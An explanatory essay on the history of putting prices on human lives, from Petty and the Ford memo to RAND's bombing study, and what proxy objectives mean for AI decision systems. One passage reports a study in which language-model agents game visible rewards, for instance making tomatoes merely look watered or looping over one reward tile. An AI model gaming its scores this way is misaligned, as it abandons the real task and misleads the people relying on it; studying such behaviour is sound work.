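# What the History of Pricing Human Lives Teaches About Objectives for AI Decision Systems

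## The basic terms: statistical lives, welfare and objectives

Governments, courts and health services often have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. A highway department, for example, faces this decision whenever it considers putting a cable barrier down the middle of a road. Since the 1600s, people have proposed numbers to guide such decisions, some of them sums of money and others counts of years. Software that allocates medical care now uses the same kinds of numbers, and language models produce their own when researchers make them choose between lives.

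Iowa's Department of Transportation began installing median cable barriers in 2003 to keep out-of-control cars from crossing into oncoming traffic. Iowa State University's *In-Service Performance Evaluation of Median Cable Barriers in Iowa* (2018) put the average installation cost at $80,803 a mile. Fatal crashes fell by 69 percent in a simple before-and-after comparison, and by 62 percent in a comparison across road segments. Crashes that only damaged property roughly doubled, probably because drivers clip the cable, which stands close to the traffic. Over an assumed working life of 20 years, the benefits were about 16 times the costs. The researchers also graded other stretches of road where a barrier could go as high, medium or low priority, or "not economically viable". Such grading requires putting deaths and dollars on one scale. Drivers on the roads in the last group would still face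 a risk that barriers could reduce, because installing them would cost too much.

### The $10 million sum

Nobody can know in advance which drivers Iowa's cable barrier will save. Most can't be identified afterwards either, since a driver who hits the cable and walks away might have survived without it. Economists call each expected death averted across such a group, whose members each get a small reduction in risk, a statistical life. An identified life is a particular person in danger now. In Marketplace's *How to value a life, statistically speaking*, the economist Spencer Banzhaf gives the example of a six-year-old girl who has fallen down a well. People get her out without asking whether she is worth $10 million or $20 million.

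The standard way to value a statistical life, which goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, starts from what people would pay for a little more safety. The US Environmental Protection Agency works the sum in the EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying next year that a policy could remove, and each would pay $100 on average to be rid of it. Removing it averts one expected death, and the group together would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The same figure comes from one person's answer, as the money divided by the size of the risk cut:

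VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

The one expected death is an average. If the 100,000 risks are independent of one another, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of these people would have died of this cause next year anyway, and some chance that two or three would have.

The $10 million is a rate, in dollars per unit of risk, and it holds only for risks about as small as the one in the question. At the same rate, a person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, which is believable, and $1 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, which is more money than most people have. Someone who takes $100 to accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death has not offered to die for $10 million. Almost nobody would accept that deal, since they wouldn't be alive to spend the money. The EPA warns that the figure is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular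 person, and adds that its rules typically change risks by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. It has proposed dropping the term VSL because it makes people think of a mugger demanding "your money or your life". *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) lists some substitutes, including a price per "micromort", a one-in-a-million chance of death. A VSL of $10 million is $10 per micromort, which sounds less like the price of a person's life.

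*Fair innings?*, a paper on how to value risk cuts over a whole lifetime, has the formal version. Write *V* for a person's expected well-being, *p* for the chance of surviving and *y* for income. Then

VSL = (∂V/∂p) ÷ (∂V/∂y)

which is the well-being that a sliver of extra survival brings, divided by the well-being that an extra dollar brings. An extra dollar usually does less for a rich person, which makes the bottom of the fraction smaller and the VSL larger.

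Agencies don't quite agree on the number. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For 2022 its figure was $12.5 million, while the default that the EPA (2024) recommends to its own analysts is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. At $14.2 million, a mile of Iowa's cable would repay its installation if it averted about 0.006 deaths over its working life, or one death for every 176 miles. (This leaves out repairs, injuries and the discounting of later years.)

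### Where the money figure comes from, and the other units

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get a benefit, here a lower risk of death. Researchers can measure it through surveys with hypothetical choices, which give stated preferences, or infer it from what people do, which gives revealed preferences. Revealed preferences usually come from data on jobs. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, told Marketplace that American workers earn about $1,000 a year more for taking on a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work. Across 10,000 such workers, that adds up to $10 million in extra pay for one expected death.

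The human capital method, which is older, values a life at the present value of the person's future earnings, sometimes minus their future consumption. It does not take people's preferences into account.

A life-year is one year of life gained. Counting life-years instead of lives gives more weight to people with longer to live. If one policy saves a person with 60 years left and another saves a person with 10 years left, the two policies are equal when counted in lives, but the first is worth six times as much when counted in life-years. The exchange rate between lives is the number of lives in one group that a decision rule or model treats as equal to one life in another, which is six in this example.

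Analysts can also convert a VSL into a value per life-year. According to the EPA, by far the most common method is to divide the VSL by the person's remaining life expectancy, which assumes that every year has the same value. For a VSL of $10 million and 40 remaining years, this gives $250,000 per year. If later years are discounted at 3 percent, the 40 years count as about 23, each worth about $433,000. Viscusi has estimated the value from labor-market data, and the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) gives $600,000 to $800,000 at the same discount rate.

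Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten extra years at a score of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. A treatment that raises someone's score from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten years adds 4 QALYs without lengthening their life.

### Prices that nobody wrote down

A highway department that ignores these figures and picks its roads by judgment still puts a price on averting a death. Suppose a mile of barrier costs $80,000. On a busy road it would avert 0.02 deaths over its working life, at a cost of $4 million per death averted. On a quiet road it would avert 0.002 deaths, at $40 million each. A department that builds on the busy road but not the quiet one has valued averting a death at between $4 million and $40 million. Each further decision can narrow the range.

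In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to Value a Life*, Lisa Robinson, who studies these methods at Harvard, gives the example of a national rule that averts 200 deaths a year. If the VSL is $12 million, the rule is worth having at a cost of $400 million but not at $4 billion. Even without a VSL, an official who approves the rule at the lower cost and rejects it at the higher one has accepted a cost of $2 million per death averted and refused one of $20 million.

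A department can't avoid trading money against lives by refusing to make the trade. If it holds that no sum of money outweighs a death, it has to build safety improvements on every road, however empty, until there is no money left for hospitals. If it leaves deaths out of the calculation because they are beyond price, it in effect values them at zero. The federal limit on fine particles in the air shows how much leaving deaths out can change the result. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* reports that the EPA expected the limit to cost about $590 million in 2032, avert 2,000 or more deaths that year, and bring benefits of over $22 billion. The cost per death averted is $295,000 at most. Without the health benefits, the calculation shows little except the $590 million cost.

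A department may also have no single price. It might spend $40 million per death averted on one road and reject a project on another that would avert deaths for $4 million each. Moving the money from the first to the second would avert ten times as many deaths, but nobody would notice this without calculating both figures. This is probably the best practical reason for writing the price down.

A single refusal to install a road barrier implies a price for a life, but it is weak evidence of what the department thinks a life is worth. The barrier would also prevent injuries, and the department may have skipped the road because of its drainage or local politics. Still, *Mortality risk, insurance, and the value of life* (Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, 2018) calls the trade between money and safety unavoidable, since safer roads, nuclear plants and aircraft all cost money.

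### Objectives and proxies

An objective function is the quantity that an optimizing system maximizes or minimizes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, divide almost any autonomous system into an objective function and an algorithm that searches for whatever scores best on it. Improving the algorithm does not correct errors in the objective.

A system that is to maximize welfare therefore needs welfare as a number. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses after converting both to money, supplies one. In the notation of *Fair innings?*, the score of a policy *P* is

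B(P) = Σ MEᵢ(P)

where MEᵢ is the change in income that would matter as much to person *i* as the policy does. Maximizing welfare then means picking the policy with the highest total. A policy worth $100 to a rich person that costs a poor person $60 scores +$40 and passes. The gainer could in principle compensate the loser, though the test doesn't require it. A distributional weight changes the sum: it is a multiplier that makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. With a weight of 2 on the poor person's dollars, the policy scores 100 − 120 = −$20 and fails. Other objectives add up life-years or QALYs and may rank the same policies differently again, so "maximize welfare" is an incomplete instruction until somebody chooses the sum.

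Whichever sum they choose will be a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. A proxy can follow its target closely across ordinary options and still mislead an optimizer. If engineers estimate how many deaths a barrier would avert on each of 1,000 roads, with some error in every estimate, the errors roughly cancel over all the roads. They don't cancel among the ten roads with the highest estimates, because a road reaches the top of the list partly by being dangerous and partly by being overestimated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The same work describes a worse variety, extremal Goodhart, in which hard optimization reaches options so unusual that the link between proxy and goal no longer holds.

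A proxy causes a different kind of trouble when it leaves things out altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine the designer of a content feed who cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Attention is limited, so they cap the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer chooses revenue plus engagement as the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true total of 16, and that no value can fall below zero. The optimizer raises revenue and engagement by taking attention from the other two. At first the true total rises too, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the optimizer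 continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, while the true total has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum if the optimization converges. They also prove a stronger result for worlds in which no attribute can change without limit while welfare stays above a given level. In such a world, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any chosen level, provided the missing attributes can fall far enough. Iowa's researchers counted the extra property-damage crashes as a drawback of the cable barrier. An optimizer that scored only fatal crashes would have installed the barrier wherever it saved any lives, however many property-damage crashes it caused.

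Language models exploit proxies too. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several in small text games with two scores, one visible to the model and a hidden one that measured what the designer wanted. In one game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also stand on a square that makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 13.26 on the visible score and 3.41 on the hidden one. In a boat race, the same model moved back and forth over a single reward tile instead of doing laps. The race is a less clear example of exploiting a proxy, because a rival model that did complete laps also collected more of the visible reward, 24.07 against 9.43. The prompts had not told the models what the games were for, which explains some of the failures, but a model that Çağatan and Zhao told to complete laps still fell well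 short of the rival. When they trained smaller models directly on the visible score, the gap between the two scores widened.

Optimizing a proxy does not always harm the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes outcomes ranging from the goal reaching its maximum along with the proxy to the goal falling to its minimum. Much depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors following a bell curve do little damage. But if huge errors are more common than huge true values, then among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a worse result. The number of options searched also matters, because software that uses a VSL to search millions of possible allocations has many more chances to land on one where the figure is badly wrong than an agency that uses it to compare four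 drafts of a regulation.

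## Valuing lives by earnings, from the 1600s to the present

The human capital method started as a way to divide taxes. In the mid-1660s England was at war with the Dutch, and William Petty, a physician and surveyor, thought that some people were paying four times the tax they should. To decide how much of the burden belonged on labour, he needed to know what the people were worth compared with the land and goods. His tract *Verbum Sapienti*, in *The Economic Writings of Sir William Petty, vol. 1*, estimates that the six million people of England and Wales spent £40 million a year. Property yielded only £15 million of this, so their labour had to supply the other £25 million. The property was worth £250 million, and at the same ratio of value to yield the labour was worth about £417 million, or £69 a head. Since only half the people worked, the average value per worker was £138.

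Petty then applied the figure to the plague. If it had killed 100,000 people beyond the usual number, the kingdom had lost nearly £7 million, and £70,000 would have been well spent on preventing that loss. Some of his contemporaries thought the plague had done the country good by purging it. Petty answered that it killed indiscriminately, and that they might have a point if it could tell "the Bees and the Drones" apart. He thus conceded that some deaths might cost the kingdom nothing, even in the first well-known use of the method to argue for saving lives. He also valued the 616,000 people he estimated Ireland had lost in the wars of 1641 to 1652 at £10,335,000, or about £17 each, a quarter of the English figure.

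Petty repeated the calculation in *Political Arithmetick* with slightly different totals. He estimated the yearly income from labour at £26 million and multiplied it by twenty, because land sold for about twenty years' rent. This came to more than £80 a head. He wanted the figure to calculate England's losses from plague, war and men leaving to serve foreign princes.

### Taxes, insurance and disease

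In 1853 William Farr, the statistician who ran England's records of births and deaths, calculated the value of an individual by taking a typical worker's future earnings and subtracting the cost of keeping that worker from childhood through old age. By this method, a baby born to an Essex labourer's wife was worth £5. According to Linnerooth's *The Evaluation of Life-Saving* (1975), Farr wanted a base for a property tax that would cover people's earning power. He also used such figures to publicise what disease cost the cities.

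Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka, statisticians at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, wanted to know how much life insurance a man should carry. They were measuring his value to his dependents, so they subtracted what he would have spent on himself from his earnings. Their book, *The Money Value of a Man*, came out in 1930. Dorothy Wiehl's 1947 review describes the tables in the revised edition, which cover every age from 21 to 64 at sixteen levels of earnings but have no rows for the retired. Dublin and Lotka said that a family's grief was outside their subject, and they advised "extreme reserve" about adding up such losses for a whole community. Insurance agents still subtract a person's own expenses from his earnings. ThinkAdvisor's *Human Life Value* (2022) tells them to take a breadwinner's income, deduct taxes, insurance premiums and the cost of self-maintenance, and capitalise the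 rest over the years to retirement.

Economists applied the method to medicine to compare diseases. In 1961, Burton Weisbrod wanted to divide medical research money among diseases, and counted each early death as the loss of a productive unit. He also added the cost of an early burial, since a funeral now costs more in present value than one in thirty years. Dorothy Rice and Barbara Cooper produced tables of expected lifetime earnings by age and sex for the Social Security Administration in 1967. Rice's cost-of-illness studies used such tables to add lost output to medical bills, and the US Public Health Service later recommended the method for studies under its authority. Part of the motive was political. Selma Mushkin, who brought the method into health economics in 1962, wrote of people who wanted to show that action against disease would bring an economic return as well as being humane.

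### The formula and three people

Modern versions replace Petty's national totals with one person's prospects. The gross value is

G = Σ Sₜ × Eₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

where Sₜ is the chance that the person is alive *t* years from now, Eₜ is what they would earn in that year, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later income count for less. The net value also subtracts Cₜ, what the person would consume:

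N = Σ Sₜ × (Eₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose three people are certain to live to 85, each consumes $30,000 a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent. The first is a 35-year-old worker who earns $60,000 a year until 65. The second is a 35-year-old who looks after relatives for no pay. The third is a 70-year-old retiree.

| Person | Gross value | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, 35 | $1,176,000 | $404,000 |
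| Unpaid carer, 35 | $0 | −$772,000 |
| The same carer, credited with $35,000 a year until 65 | $686,000 | −$86,000 |
| Retiree, 70 | $0 | −$358,000 |

The retiree's net value is below zero even if she lives entirely on her own savings, because her heirs would get the money sooner if she died. The carer's value rises once an analyst assigns a wage to her work. Analysts in the 1970s did this for housewives, crediting them with the earnings of service workers such as maids and cooks. The carer's value then depends mostly on which paid job the analyst thinks hers resembles.

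The discount rate greatly affects how children are valued. At 3 percent, a newborn who will earn $60,000 a year from age 20 to 65 has a gross value of about $815,000, which is 69 percent of the worker's. At 7 percent, the newborn's value falls to $211,000 and the worker's to $745,000, which lowers the ratio to 28 percent. Rice and Cooper printed results for several rates rather than choosing one.

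*Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* (Robinson, 1986) reports some official American values of life for 1972, calculated at a 2 percent discount rate. A white man in his late twenties with a college degree was valued at $475,000. Among high school dropouts of the same age, a white man was valued at $248,000, a black man at $165,000, a white woman at $140,000 and a black woman at $108,000. A white male dropout aged 62 was valued at $41,000. By these figures, the college graduate was worth more than four of the black women, or nearly twelve of the 62-year-old men.

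The gross form includes a person's own consumption in his value, though it still values the retiree at zero. Rashi Fein argued for the gross form in 1958 with the example of a bachelor who earns $5,000 a year and spends all of it. The bachelor's net value is zero, although he enjoys his life, and Fein thought the purpose of the economy was to let people enjoy their lives.

### The case for counting earnings

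James Robinson defends the human capital method, which economists often treat as a crude stand-in for willingness to pay, the rival method that largely displaced it in American regulation. He points out that it uses observable data that government statisticians publish, namely life tables, employment rates and wages. It also has a respectable theory behind it, which he traces to the English economists Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, who saw government as an investor in society's resources. Pigou argued that the country invested too little in health, nutrition and education, partly because poor children had few chances to develop their skills, and that the returns to spending more would be high. A government investing in this way needs to know how much output a disease destroys, regardless of what patients would pay to avoid it.

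The two methods come apart most clearly over people who take little care of themselves. Young men who drive recklessly reveal a low valuation of their own safety, so a strict willingness-to-pay analysis would spend little on protecting them. A suicide prevention programme would do worse still. The human capital method gives both a high score, because the people they save have decades of work ahead. (Suicide rates were highest among people over 65, though, and a programme for them would score badly.)

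Its defenders also describe the figure as a lower bound. If a programme pays for itself in earnings and medical savings alone, then counting the pain, grief and lost enjoyment it prevents can only strengthen the case. This is a good argument for approving programmes but not for rejecting them, since a programme that fails on earnings might pass easily on a fuller count. It doesn't help with ranking either, because the bound is much further from the truth for some people than for others. For the retiree it is zero, however much she values her life.

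James Robinson considers earnings-based figures invalid for choosing between programmes that serve different groups, because wages partly reflect who got into good schools and good entry-level jobs, and some people have no wages at all.

### From accident costs to the Ford memo

Officials used the figures to reject proposals anyway. *Value of Human Life* (Linnerooth, 1979) describes how the method was first used to set life insurance, then to add up the losses from accidents and disease, and later to measure the benefits of programmes that save lives. In an early use in aviation, a 1958 study for the Federal Aviation Administration valued preventing a passenger's death at $185,000, the average passenger's discounted income. Gary Fromm's 1962 study added losses to the family, the employer and others, and valued a death in private flying at $422,000 and one on an airliner at $373,000. The armed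 forces could instead price a pilot at the cost of training a replacement, as RAND did with bomber crews.

In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) added up every cost of a road death that it could quantify and got $200,725. This included $132,000 for lost wages, $33,000 for lost home and family duties, $10,000 for pain and suffering, and $900 for the funeral. The agency wrote that it had not put a value on life and that it hoped nobody would treat the total as the most society should spend to save one.

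The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, did so within two years. Linnerooth describes a 1974 report on guards to stop cars sliding under trucks. The guards would have prevented 180 deaths a year, worth $36 million at $200,000 each, but cost $310 million, so the department rejected them. The cost was about $1.7 million per death prevented, or roughly $11 million in today's prices. The department now values preventing a death at $14.2 million, which would have justified the guards.

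Ford's memo used the same $200,000. In 1973 two Ford analysts, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, estimated what it would cost to stop fuel leaking from cars that roll over in a crash:

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths averted | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns averted | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles averted | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | $49.5 million |
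| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5 million |

Mark Dowie published the memo in *Mother Jones* in 1977, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Readers concluded that Ford had priced its customers' lives at $200,000 and decided to let them burn. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered one year's American cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, and Ford had prepared it for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA. The judge in the best-known Pinto trial did not let the jury see the memo. Schwartz still accepted that Ford had passed over cheap improvements to the Pinto's tank partly to save money.

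The corrected account is less damning for Ford but more damning for the method. A regulator published a partial count of losses, with a warning attached, and a company followed normal procedure in using it to argue that a safety rule wasn't worth adopting. With the other items unchanged, any value above about $690,000 per death would have made the rule's estimated benefits exceed its costs.

### Early deaths as savings

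The Czech smoking study applied the net form's logic to a national budget. Philip Morris, which made most of the country's cigarettes, commissioned it from the consultancy Arthur D. Little, and it became public in 2001. The consultants concluded that smoking had brought the Czech treasury a net gain of 5.8 billion koruna, about $147 million, in 1999. The gains they counted included nearly 1.2 billion koruna that the state saved on health care, pensions and housing because smokers died early. Philip Morris apologised after an international outcry.

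The savings from early death were a small part of the total. Taxes and duties connected with tobacco brought in about 20.3 billion koruna, against 15.6 billion in costs, so the treasury would have gained from smoking even without those savings. The consultants also counted about 1.4 billion koruna of income tax that the state lost because smokers died early, so by their own figures the deaths cost the treasury slightly more than they saved. The comparison also left out that people who give up smoking spend the money on other things, many of which the state taxes too.

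The study still fails as a guide to policy. If smoking had killed the same number of people a few years later in life, just after they stopped paying income tax, the deaths would have looked like a clear gain. The government does stop paying a pension when a pensioner dies, but it is a mistake to treat the treasury's balance as the country's welfare. That balance left out the smokers' own interest in staying alive.

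### Paying the bereaved

Lost earnings are much easier to justify as a measure when courts must set compensation for deaths that have already happened. Such compensation predates Petty. Under Anglo-Saxon law, a killer owed the victim's family a sum called the *wer*, which rose with the victim's rank. Parman (2017), in *Valuing Life and Other Non-monetary Benefits*, calls lifetime earnings an uncontested component of damages but notes that they are an awkward measure for a stay-at-home parent.

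The largest public experiment with such awards followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Within two weeks, Congress set up a Victim Compensation Fund, partly to protect the airlines from lawsuits. Families who accepted its money gave up their right to sue the airlines. The law told the fund's administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, to consider each victim's economic loss. His staff projected the victim's earnings, subtracted what the victim would have consumed, and added a uniform $250,000 for the death itself, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependent. They deducted life insurance and similar payments, as the law required. Their standard tables stopped at an income of $231,000 a year.

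The fund made awards for 2,880 deaths, of $250,000 to $7.1 million, with an average of about $2.1 million. Feinberg met many of the families and found that they took the amounts as judgments of what the people they had lost were worth. In his book *What Is Life Worth?* (2005), he concluded that if Congress ever created such a fund again, every family should receive the same amount. He followed that principle in 2007 when he distributed donations after the shooting at Virginia Tech.

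What Congress did is defensible. A family that had lived on a bond trader's salary had lost more income than one that had lived on a dishwasher's, and could have sued for it. Equal awards of $2.1 million might have led the richest families to sue, which the fund was meant to prevent. Feinberg's objection is strongest if the money is a public gesture towards the dead. If the money replaces lost support, unequal payments make sense, and a family the victim had not supported has no such loss to replace.

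### Deciding whom to protect

A value of zero for lost support becomes absurd when an official uses it to decide which deaths to prevent. Suppose a city can spend $5 million either on a barrier that will save five workers like the one in the table or on carbon monoxide alarms that will save 500 retirees. In the gross form, the barrier passes with benefits of $5.9 million, while the alarms fail because their benefits are zero. In the net form, the alarms score about −$179 million before their purchase price is counted, so a system that maximized this sum would reject them even if they were free. The economist Ely Devons made the same complaint in 1961 about a British study of road accidents, which he called "quantification gone mad". The study's method implied that killing more old people on the roads would reduce the country's net loss.

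The trouble is that the calculation counts only the survivors' losses. That is reasonable after a death, when the person who died can't receive anything, but before a death the people at risk are still alive and have the largest stake in the decision. Two French engineers, Jacques Thédié and Claude Abraham, seem to have been the first to say outright, in 1961, that a death is worth preventing even if it costs the community nothing. The economist E. J. Mishan later pointed out that a bachelor with no dependents has no reason to buy flight insurance, yet may want to avoid a crash as much as anyone. The amount of insurance he buys reflects his concern for other people, so it can't measure what he would pay for a safer aircraft.

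Schelling proposed instead to ask the people at risk what they would pay for safety. He saw no reason why that amount should equal their expected loss of earnings, or differ from it by any fixed amount. A retiree with no earnings might pay a good deal. By 1967 two members of the Federal Aviation Administration's own staff wanted to give up the earnings method, and denied that it measured even the minimum value of a life saved.

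Officials who still valued lives by earnings could avoid the worst comparisons between people by using one average for everybody. In 1972, the White House science office multiplied income per head by the average number of years of life lost in a road death, and got $140,000. Howard Gates, who worked on the study, explained that without an average, the death of Ed Cole, the president of General Motors, would cost the economy much more than that of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and that neither man would accept this. The average still measured only income, and at $140,000 a death, both airbags and the proposed air pollution standards failed their cost-benefit tests.

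## The RAND bombing study that gave aircrews no weight, 1949 to 1963

In 1950 the RAND Corporation gave the US Air Force a plan for bombing the Soviet Union that put no value on the lives of the Air Force's own crews, whereas the regulators of the 1960s and 1970s put at least some figure on a death. RAND, a research institute in California, began in 1946 as an Air Force-funded project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became independent two years later. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) reconstructs the episode from RAND's archives and traces the modern value of a statistical life back to it.

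The mathematician Warren Weaver, who sat on RAND's board, hoped to find numerical measures of "military worth" for comparing any gadget, tactic or strategy with the alternatives. In 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, the Air Force gave RAND its first big chance to try this by asking it to design a first strike. A team led by Edwin Paxson simulated air combat, wrote hundreds of equations and compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers. The objective was to do as much damage as possible with fixed amounts of money and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes an atomic bomb explode.

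The team finished in 1950 and recommended sending huge numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys with no atomic bomb on board. It expected that Soviet defences would shoot down a great many but that enough would get through.

### Why the cheap planes won

Decoys help more bombs get through, as some invented figures show. Suppose the attacker has 100 bombs, and the defenders can shoot down 300 planes but can't tell which ones carry bombs. If 400 planes fly, the defenders destroy three-quarters of them and about 25 bombs arrive. If 1,000 planes fly, the defenders destroy 30 percent and about 70 bombs arrive. Adding 600 decoys nearly triples the damage with the same number of bombs.

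A faster plane would be harder to hit, so it would get more bombs through and bring more crews home. But it would cost more, and Paxson's objective gave no weight to the crews' survival. An optimizer with that objective would buy faster planes only when they delivered bombs more cheaply than a larger number of slower planes.

The assumption that the stock of fissile material was fixed pushed the study in the same direction. The team couldn't spend money on more bombs, so a large budget went into planes instead. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, complained that many of the decoys had little purpose except to draw fire. He thought the limit made sense for a war next month but not for a force that would take years to build, since more fissile material could be produced with time and money. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes how production was speeding up. Hounshell (1997),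 in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, writes that the study ignored the scarcity of fissile material altogether. But Hirshleifer objected to the limit in a June 1950 memo, so Banzhaf's account of a fixed stock is probably right.

The team also assumed a single strike, so a surviving crew had no value in the model, not even the military value of being able to fly again the next week. And the bombers had to fly from North America, although the Air Force planned to refuel at forward bases overseas. Banzhaf counts this requirement as another advantage for propeller planes, presumably because early jets burned fuel so fast. Because the model covered only one strike, it also left out the effect of bases on how often a plane can fly. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* quotes General Hoyt Vandenberg telling senators that a plane that has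 to refuel two or three times in the air flies two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20.

Even the equations for air combat gave kill rates of 60 percent, when experience in the Second World War suggested about 2 percent. With so many errors in the model, it isn't clear that putting a value on the crews would have been enough to change the recommendation.

### A plan that pilots hated

Air Force officers were furious. Banzhaf told Marketplace that they asked whether RAND had thought about the lives of the pilots and crew, and that RAND's people said no, because they didn't know how to put a number on those lives. The Air Force shelved the plan.

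Many of the senior officers had been pilots. They also wanted the new turbojets, but RAND had offered them a mass of aircraft like those of the last war. Some had never believed that academics could contribute to strategy. A faster bomber would have both protected crews and pleased pilots, so the officers' anger is poor evidence of how much they would have paid for the crews' safety alone. They were still right that the objective left out something important.

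RAND retreated quickly. Paxson's assistant, Edward Quade, rushed out a follow-up in which he considered only which type of bomber to buy, took the Air Force's own attack plan as given and allowed for repeated strikes. Edward Barlow's proposal for RAND's next big study, on air defence, shrank from 100 pages to 16. In it, he warned that analysts tend to drop from serious consideration whatever they can't yet measure. Barlow (1951) set out the study's main assumptions in *RAND Air Defense Analysis* and invited the Air Force to scrutinize them.

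According to Hounshell, the air defence study failed too, and RAND then gave up on a general theory of air warfare. Its analysts did much better with narrower questions, such as where to base bombers. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined how the choice of bases affected costs and bomber losses in the air and on the ground.

### The criterion problem

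The underlying difficulty was choosing proxies for objectives that nobody can measure fully, which RAND's staff called the criterion problem. Paxson's team could count aircrew deaths, and one alternative version of its model minimized lives lost per unit of damage. But the team had no rate for trading lives against dollars, so it could account for either the crews or the money, but not both.

Hirshleifer explained the gap by comparing the Air Force with a firm. A firm can maximize profit because its sales and inputs all have dollar prices. The bombing study had no price for crews or for damage to the enemy. Planners could value a crewman at the cost of training a replacement, say $10,000, but the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 in machines to save him. There must be some limit to what it would sacrifice, and Hirshleifer thought planners should, "cold-blooded as it may sound", value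 lost men at that limit.

In January 1951 six RAND economists, including Hirshleifer, Armen Alchian and Charles Hitch, took up the question in a paper called "What Is the Best System?". They agreed that society would refuse to pay beyond some price to save military lives, so some exchange ratio between lives and dollars must exist. But they thought any analyst's prediction of that ratio would be very uncertain. In the meantime, an analyst could work out the efficient frontier, the set of plans that no other plan beats on one count without doing worse on another.

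Suppose five plans would do equal damage. (The figures are again invented.)

| Plan | Cost | Expected crew deaths | Cost plus deaths at $500,000 each | Cost plus deaths at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.0 billion | 3,000 | $2.50 billion | $4.00 billion |
| B | $1.2 billion | 2,000 | $2.20 billion | $3.20 billion |
| C | $1.5 billion | 2,200 | $2.60 billion | $3.70 billion |
| D | $1.8 billion | 1,000 | $2.30 billion | $2.80 billion |
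| E | $2.8 billion | 500 | $3.05 billion | $3.30 billion |

An analyst can reject plan C without deciding what a life is worth, because plan B costs less and kills fewer people. The other four plans form the frontier. Moving from A to B costs $200,000 per death averted, from B to D $600,000, and from D to E $2 million. A planner who gives crews no weight picks A. Counting Hirshleifer's $10,000 in training per death doesn't change that choice, because B would save $10 million in training but cost $200 million more than A. A general who picks D is willing to pay $600,000 per death averted but not $2 million.

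Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, wanted the analyst to stop at the frontier and let officials choose from it. They cared about casualties both because heavy losses hurt morale and because "we are interested in lives for their own sake". They looked at the usual sources for a price, including court awards, lost income and past government decisions, and concluded that none gave a generally valid value of human life.

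Alchian and his colleagues, including Hitch, had been more ambitious in 1951. They reasoned that whichever plan the generals picked would imply a definite ratio, so designers who learned it early could look for the plan with the lowest combined cost. In the table, that plan is B at $500,000 a life and D at $1 million. The economists admitted that learning the ratio was probably impossible for the bombers. Still, they wanted analysts to do more than present a frontier when possible, because a frontier doesn't rank the plans on it.

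The argument for learning the ratio early is stronger than the table suggests, because designers settle many details of a bomber before a general sees any plan. If one team installs an escape hatch at $2 million per life saved while another leaves out armour that would save lives at $100,000 each, they waste money just as a highway department does when it has no single price for a life. The general can't choose the better combination if nobody has drawn it up. Giving all the designers a single ratio prevents this waste, but it also hides the moral choice inside the design, where the general may never notice it. That is a good reason to design at several ratios and show what each one achieves.

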